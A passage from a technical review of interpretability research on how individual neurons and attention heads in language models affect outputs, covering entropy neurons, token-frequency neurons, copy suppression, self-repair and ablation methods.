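Since one gated neuron can push in two directions, some recent work describes its positive and negative activations as if they belonged to two neurons. Cammarata, for example, calls them "poles" and estimates that 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Describing each pole separately also avoids the problem with the flip, because flipping a neuron swaps the labels "positive" and "negative" but leaves the same contexts paired with the same changes to the logits.

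These percentages are preliminary and don't measure how often each pole is active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested a separate claim from the same research group, that a model needs only a small share of its neurons on any one token. Tigges and colleagues had found that keeping only the most strongly activated 7.8% of neurons in the selected parts of one Qwen model raised the loss by just 2.9%. Across 23 models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Gemma 3, for example, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

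Such a result can be consistent with the damage that Kong and colleagues caused by changing only negative gate values. Keeping the strongest activations doesn't necessarily discard closed gates, since a large linear input can still make their activations strong. Tigges and colleagues have a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative activations", which suggests that closed gates with negative linear inputs deserve separate attention.

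Two poles may also be too few to describe a neuron. The "again" neuron raises "again" in two quite different situations that belong to the same pole. The gate is open in one, with no apparent pattern, and closed in the other, where "again" is likely. A description based on the pole's strongest examples would cover "door" and "volcanoes" but leave out "once again", the only case in which raising "again" has an obvious use.

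## Whether interventions confirm what the projection says

A neuron's vocabulary projection predicts how changing its activation will affect the logits. If the neuron's projection value for "1984" is −2 and its activation drops from 3 to 0.5, the logit of "1984" should rise by 5, before the final normalization rescales the change. Researchers test such predictions by changing the activation while the model reads a text, without changing its weights.

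Researchers usually intervene on a neuron in one of three ways. Ablation sets its activation to zero or, in "mean ablation", to its average over many texts. Fixing the activation at a series of chosen values shows how the output changes as the neuron fires more strongly. Patching replaces the activation, or the output of a whole attention head or layer, with its value from a run on a different prompt.

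For a neuron in the last layer, the result follows from a short formula. Let $z$ be the logits, $\sigma$ the standard deviation by which the final normalization divides the stream, and $\sigma'$ its value after the intervention. Leaving out constant terms, a change of $\Delta a$ in the activation gives

$$z' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(z + \frac{\Delta a}{\sigma}\,W_U w_{out}\right)$$

The projection gives only the term $W_U w_{out}$. The factor $\sigma/\sigma'$ multiplies every logit, including those of tokens with a projection value of zero. If the neuron is in an earlier layer, later layers also process the change and can amplify or cancel it.

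### Entropy neurons

Neuron L23.945, in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model, looks useless in projection. Its logit effects vary less between tokens than those of any other neuron in the model, so they barely change the probabilities. Yet its weights are the fifteenth largest in the model. Training penalizes large weights, so the weights of a neuron that did nothing should have shrunk.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron works through $\sigma$ by writing a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalization divides by a larger $\sigma$ and all the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident but still ranks the tokens in the same order. They called it an entropy neuron.

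Suppose the stream has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores completely. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2+17.3^2}=20$, so every logit halves:

| | Stream length | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.44 |
| With the neuron | 20 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.83 |

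The projection of this neuron is exactly zero for all three tokens, but the top token loses 20 percentage points.

To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the entropy neuron, L23.945, at increasing values and did the same with 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Only the entropy neuron greatly increased the normalization scale. The entropy of the prediction rose with it, while the rank of the true next token hardly changed.

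They also found a neuron one layer earlier, L22.2882, whose output weights point nearly opposite to those of L23.945 (cosine −0.886). Fixing its activation at larger values lowered the normalization scale and made the model more confident. Adding a vector can shorten the residual stream only if the stream already points partly the other way, so the stream must normally contain a component along L23.945's direction for L22.2882 to cancel.

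Fixing a neuron's activation may set it to a value the neuron rarely reaches in real text. Gurnee and colleagues also found that raising the activation of L23.945 sometimes lowered the entropy. They left open whether the model uses the neuron to regulate its confidence.

### Separating the direct effect from the normalization

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on web text in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They mean-ablated neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small and measured the change in the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. This change is a neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the normalization scale held at its original value to measure the neuron's direct effect, which is the part that a projection can describe.

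The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. So ignoring the normalization makes little difference for most last-layer neurons in GPT-2 small, but for a few it misses most of the effect.

Stolfo and colleagues also explained how a neuron can write so much to the residual stream while barely changing the logits. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds perpendicular directions in the stream and orders them by how much the matrix scales each one. In GPT-2 small, the scaling falls almost to zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those. This "null space" may partly be a by-product of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches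 off parts of the network. The version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more marked null space than the version trained without it.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B. The normalization accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, even the neurons that most resemble entropy neurons act largely through other mechanisms.

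One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, 11.2378, seems to act as a hedge. Its activity slightly worsens predictions that are already right but reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong. It matters most in repeated text, where models become very confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the second copy, kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made the neuron much less active, so it appears to respond to those heads.

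### Token frequency neurons

The same paper describes neurons whose projections follow how common each token is. If a neuron adds $c\log f_i$ to the logit of every token $i$, where $f_i$ is the token's frequency in the training text, the new probabilities are

$$p_i' \propto p_i\,f_i^{\,c}$$

With $c=0.1$, a token 1,000 times as common as another gains a factor of about 2 relative to it, and with $c=-0.1$ it loses the same factor.

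Such a neuron raises a large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest, so it can have the high variance that marks a partition neuron. But its projection values change gradually with token frequency and need not form two groups. Plotting them against log frequency would distinguish it from a partition neuron. A list of extreme tokens could mislead, because one end would contain very common words and the other obscure fragments that look like noise. Some of the late GPT-2 neurons that Geva and colleagues described as promoting rare tokens may be of this type.

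Stolfo and colleagues looked for token frequency neurons by mean-ablating last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M, whose training text is public. They then restored the logits' component along the log-frequency direction to its value before the ablation. If this correction removes most of the change in loss, the neuron was acting mainly through token frequency. The correction removed about 60% of the change for the clearest cases in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B. For some other neurons it made the change larger, which means their frequency effect normally offsets another of their effects. The percentages are therefore not strict shares of the total change in loss.

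When neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M fires more strongly, the model's output moves closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text, even though the neuron's weights lower the logits of common tokens and raise those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, so lowering them brings the output closer to the true frequencies. The projection gives the right signs for the logits, but predicting the neuron's effect on the whole distribution also requires knowing what the model already predicted.

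### Models without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the final normalization, they should stop working in a model that has none. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues built such models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). In GPT-2's normalization step, LayerNorm, they replaced the standard deviation with a constant, one normalization block at a time, and kept training the model so it could adapt. For GPT-2 medium this took 500 training steps. The final loss on web text was 2.76, compared with 2.74 for a control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

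They then mean-ablated the three clearest entropy neurons of GPT-2 medium. These differ from L23.945, which belongs to a replication of GPT-2 with different weights. All three ablations raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm.

This result strongly supports the proposed mechanism, but the ablations also had a much smaller effect in the control model. The extra training had therefore already weakened the neurons, and removing LayerNorm eliminated their remaining effect. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. We would expect this drop if neurons that spread out the prediction had stopped working, although Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes contributed.

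The same models show how much LayerNorm disturbs direct logit attribution, the counterpart of vocabulary projection for a running model. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared the attributed effect on the correct token's logit with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect, and without LayerNorm it was zero. Some of that 49% may be harmless, since a change shared by all the logits doesn't affect the probabilities. But the discrepancy is a reason not to infer the exact size of an effect from a projection.

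### Suppression by attention heads

The best-documented case of suppression in a running model is an attention head, not a neuron. *Copy Suppression* describes head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit of a token that earlier components predict if that token has already appeared in the text. For example, if a passage has mentioned Paris and the earlier layers predict the name again without good reason, the head lowers the logit for "Paris". This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact and improves the model's calibration.

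A suppression neuron lowers the logits of the same tokens whenever its activation is positive. The copy suppression head can lower the logit of almost any token, depending on what the text contains and what the earlier layers predict, so projecting one of its outputs shows only what it did in that context.

*Copying Before Suppression* compared an intervention with a projection directly in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average and picked the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the correct name over a repeated one. They then projected the outputs of the three chosen heads and found that all three lowered the repeated name's logit, by 6.22, 2.10 and 7.27. So the two methods agree on the sign for the heads with the largest effects. The experiment doesn't show that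 a head with a negative projection generally matters when removed.

### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Removing a component often does less damage than its direct contribution would suggest, because other components seem to compensate. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They observed it between whole layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B and also found late MLP layers that suppress the most likely token.

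Erasure can make a model appear to repair itself after a layer is removed. If a late layer lowers a token's logit in proportion to how strongly earlier layers promote it, removing one of those earlier layers also reduces the erasure, so the logit falls less than expected. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to the attention head it studies, because removing a component that copies a word too confidently leaves that head with nothing to suppress.

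Rushing and Nanda later traced part of self-repair to normalization and part to a few late MLP neurons. These neurons oppose the output of an earlier attention head, and their opposing effect weakens when that head is removed. This is evidence about single neurons, whereas the Hydra effect concerns layers and copy suppression concerns an attention head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

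### Late layers in three recent studies

Three studies from 2026 measured what late layers do in quite different tasks, and their results give only mixed support to the idea of late suppression. All three examined whole layers or attention heads.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the study of letter counting, used 10,000 prompts whose answers were 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, but simple classifiers could read the correct count from the stream at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers. Qwen2.5-3B spreads the suppression over its last two layers, while in Llama-3.2-3B it comes almost entirely from the last MLP (about 7.5%, compared with 0.2% for the last layer's attention heads).

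These percentages are only indirect evidence of suppression. They measure changes in the gap between the probabilities of the model's chosen answer and the correct one, as read through the logit lens. The gap grows if a layer lowers the probability of the correct count, but it also grows if the layer only promotes the wrong one, and Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" almost regardless of the question. The researchers also used only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the final layer. Patching gave weaker support. In the clearest case, replacing the activations of one late attention head in Qwen with those from a prompt with the right answer made the result 10% to 15% worse. The study shows that the last layers favour a default answer over the correct count, but not that particular neurons suppress the correct count.

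*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* shows that the importance of late MLPs can depend on the task within one model. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 were among the four most influential components under patching with 71 prompt pairs. When it had to infer whether a time horizon was short or long, the MLPs that stood out were mostly in layers 8 to 11 and layer 18, plus one in layer 27. A large patching effect doesn't show that a layer suppresses anything, since a layer that promotes the chosen answer would have one too.

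The third study concerns instructions of the form "do not use the word X". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is", and forbade that answer. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to give the word anyway and in 44% when the word had been a near-certain choice. For the near-certain words, the figures below compare prompts on which the model obeyed with those on which it failed:

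| | Obeyed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X without the instruction | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Probability of X with the instruction | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Last MLP's effect on the logit of X, with the instruction | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Last attention layer's effect, with the instruction | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The last MLP raises the forbidden word's logit even when the model obeys, though by less than when it fails (+9.7 instead of +12.4). These positive totals are consistent with the older view that MLPs work by promotion, but they don't rule out suppression, because each is a sum over thousands of neurons. The lower total could mean that prediction neurons fired less, that suppression neurons fired more, or both. The figures also cover only the forbidden word's logit. If the MLP raised the logits of rival answers by a similar amount, it would barely change the forbidden word's probability.

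Rana tested where the instruction takes effect by copying the stream from a run without the instruction into a run with it, at the position where the model answers. Copying the stream after the last layer necessarily restores the original prediction, and in prompts where the model obeyed, this raised the probability of X by 0.38. Copying the stream two layers earlier raised the probability by at most 0.07, so the last two layers could recreate most of the suppression, presumably by reading the instruction from earlier positions. Patching a single attention layer never changed the probability by more than 0.10, and Rana didn't patch the MLP outputs. The suppression therefore clearly happens late, but its source within those layers remains unknown.

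A model can also avoid a word by promoting alternatives. In their experiments on negation, Zhou and colleagues found that this mattered more than suppressing the excluded answers. For example, when a prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source, one feature in a late MLP promoted "Windows".

### Counterweights and misleading ablations

Self-repair makes it harder to check a projection by ablating one neuron. Suppose an early neuron adds 4 logits to the lead of "True" over "False", and a later neuron that responds to it subtracts 1. Ablating the early neuron removes both contributions, so the lead falls by 3 rather than the 4 its projection predicts. The later neuron seems to have repaired a quarter of the damage, although it has only stopped subtracting its 1 logit. Ablating the later neuron raises the lead by 1 if the early neuron is intact, but changes nothing if the early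 neuron has already been ablated.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They call the later neuron a counterweight. They had four models answer "True" or "False" to pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer.

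They then chose other components from the weights alone, keeping those whose projections had words for truth or falsehood at either end. Most of the examples they describe are single MLP neurons, but the set also includes directions from attention heads and whole MLPs. In the projection of one Llama neuron, L23.n8972, the lowest tokens are "lie", "lies" and "lying" and the highest are word fragments, a pattern much like that of a suppression neuron.

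Next they varied the core neuron's activation between its value on the given statement and its value on the partner statement. They expressed the result as a dose $\lambda$, which is +1 for the original value and −1 for a complete swap. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. The contribution followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

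A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is called a counterweight because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. One with a positive slope is called a relay because it passes the signal on. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two further doses fairly well.

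The counterweights already opposed the core before any intervention. In the unmodified model, L23.n8972 slightly hindered the right answer, contributing −0.10, but it helped by up to 0.25 once the core's signal had reversed strongly enough. The contribution of a neuron in Qwen went from −5.7 to +8.7. Changes in the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of such shifts in the cases checked.

The dose also explains why different kinds of ablation give different answers. If $m$ is the midpoint between the core's two natural values and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the original one, setting the activation to $v$ amounts to a dose of

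$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

If a neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 6 on the false one, setting it to 6 is a complete swap. Setting it to zero is a dose of −7, which moves the activation four times as far. An experimenter who zeroed the neuron to delete its information about truth would instead reverse that information and greatly exaggerate the result. Mean ablation is usually milder, but in their data it reached doses as large as 5.1 on some pairs.

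Their interventions did not consistently confirm the projections. Some components with clear truth words in their projections had no effect on the answer in the unmodified model, and others worked against it. The weights helped predict how strongly a component would respond to the core, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models, but not whether it would be a counterweight or a relay. Finding the sign therefore required an intervention.

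The experiments are too narrow to show that this is the single explanation of self-repair. They cover one task with a one-word answer and a name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten attention heads that could respond followed the same law. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components with readable projections, so the share of counterweights among them is weak evidence of how common counterweights are among neurons in general. They also accept that some components elsewhere might normally be inactive and switch on only after an ablation.

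### Ablating suppression neurons as a class

No study seems to have ablated suppression neurons as a class. Gurnee and colleagues identified them from their weights and recorded when they fire, but intervened only on entropy neurons and on neurons that control attention heads. Stolfo and colleagues also tested single neurons of other types, as did Baroni and colleagues. Some of the counterweights may well be suppression neurons, but Ahmad and colleagues selected them by topic, not by skew or kurtosis.

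Kong and colleagues came closest to testing suppression neurons as a class. They damaged models' grammar by removing the negative gate values of about 1% of the neurons in each layer, but they didn't select suppression neurons.

The last layer would be a good place to start removing suppression neurons, because they are common there and no later component can compensate for their removal. With the normalization scale held fixed, the change in the logits is the sum of the neurons' projections, each multiplied by the change in that neuron's activation, so it can be calculated without an experiment. Nobody has measured how much probability the suppressed tokens would gain in real text, or whether the model's predictions would get worse.

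Researchers could mean-ablate all the last-layer suppression neurons of GPT-2 or Pythia together and compare the result with the effect of ablating the same number of other neurons with similar weights and firing rates. If the ensemble hypothesis is right, the probabilities of years, pronouns and other suppressed groups should become less well calibrated. Also ablating the suppression neurons one at a time would show how redundant they are. In a gated model, researchers would also have to use recorded activations to select the neurons, because the skew of the projection doesn't show whether a neuron usually raises or lowers the affected logits.
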